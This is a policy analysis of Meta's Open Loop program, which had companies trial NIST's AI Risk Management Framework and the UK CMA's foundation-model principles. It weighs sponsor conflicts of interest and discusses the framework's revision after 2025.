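A milder version of the worry does apply, because NIST depends on companies to tell it what they do, and whoever pays for a study largely decides the questions. Open Loop examined whether NIST's guidance was clear and workable for companies. A consumer group with the same budget might have asked whether customers could tell when a chatbot was wrong, or how many leaks the draft's actions would have prevented. NIST would have learned something quite different about the same text, and might have written longer guidance instead of more flexible guidance.

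Open Loop has published results that were awkward for its sponsor. In 2020, when Facebook was promoting self-assessment, Open Loop reported that most companies never judged how serious their risks were. This is a reason to trust its reports of companies' difficulties more than the policies it derives from them. If a participant couldn't tell which actions applied to it, NIST can show the same text to other companies and see whether they have the same trouble. A recommendation for flexible standards is harder to check this way, and it deserves more caution because Meta stood to benefit from it.

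### NIST's guidance and Open Loop since 2025

The AI RMF, which Congress had called for in 2020, remained in place after the executive order was revoked in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove from the framework references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST says a revised version is in progress.

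These deletions don't match anything in Open Loop's summaries of what the companies wanted. They could also affect the Generative AI Profile, whose 12 risks cover disinformation campaigns, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The instruction, as NIST reports it, concerns only the main framework, so the profile may stay as it is. Companies would then have a companion document covering risks that the framework no longer mentions. For synthetic content, a topic of the first round, NIST could still justify labels as a defense against fraud and fake sexual images, but it would have to leave out disinformation, one of the main reasons people gave for them in 2024.

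Open Loop has said that its American findings can inform future versions of both texts, so the revision gives its two reports another chance to have an effect. A request to define roles in the value chain doesn't conflict with anything the White House ordered, but it does have to compete with newer instructions for attention. Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, NIST is adding the term "super intelligence" to its communications, and its program page already uses the term where it would once have written "AI". On that page, NIST calls its information technology laboratory a "neutral convener" of organizations that disagree, but also promises that it will be "an active voice for industry" on standards. Companies that want to influence NIST may need a program like Open Loop less if NIST itself offers to speak for them.

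Meta's *Open Loop’s policy prototyping program in the United Kingdom* describes Open Loop's next trial, launched in September 2024, which tested the principles that the Competition and Markets Authority had written for the market in AI foundation models. As in the United States, a group of businesses tried out a public body's text, and the trial produced recommendations for later versions. The conflict of interest was greater in Britain because the authority regulates markets in which Meta sells advertising and develops AI models, whereas NIST is not a regulator.

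The British report appeared in February 2025. Open Loop's home page lists five reports from 2023, five from 2024 and only this one since, alongside an announcement of a new series of workshops called Open Loop Sprints.
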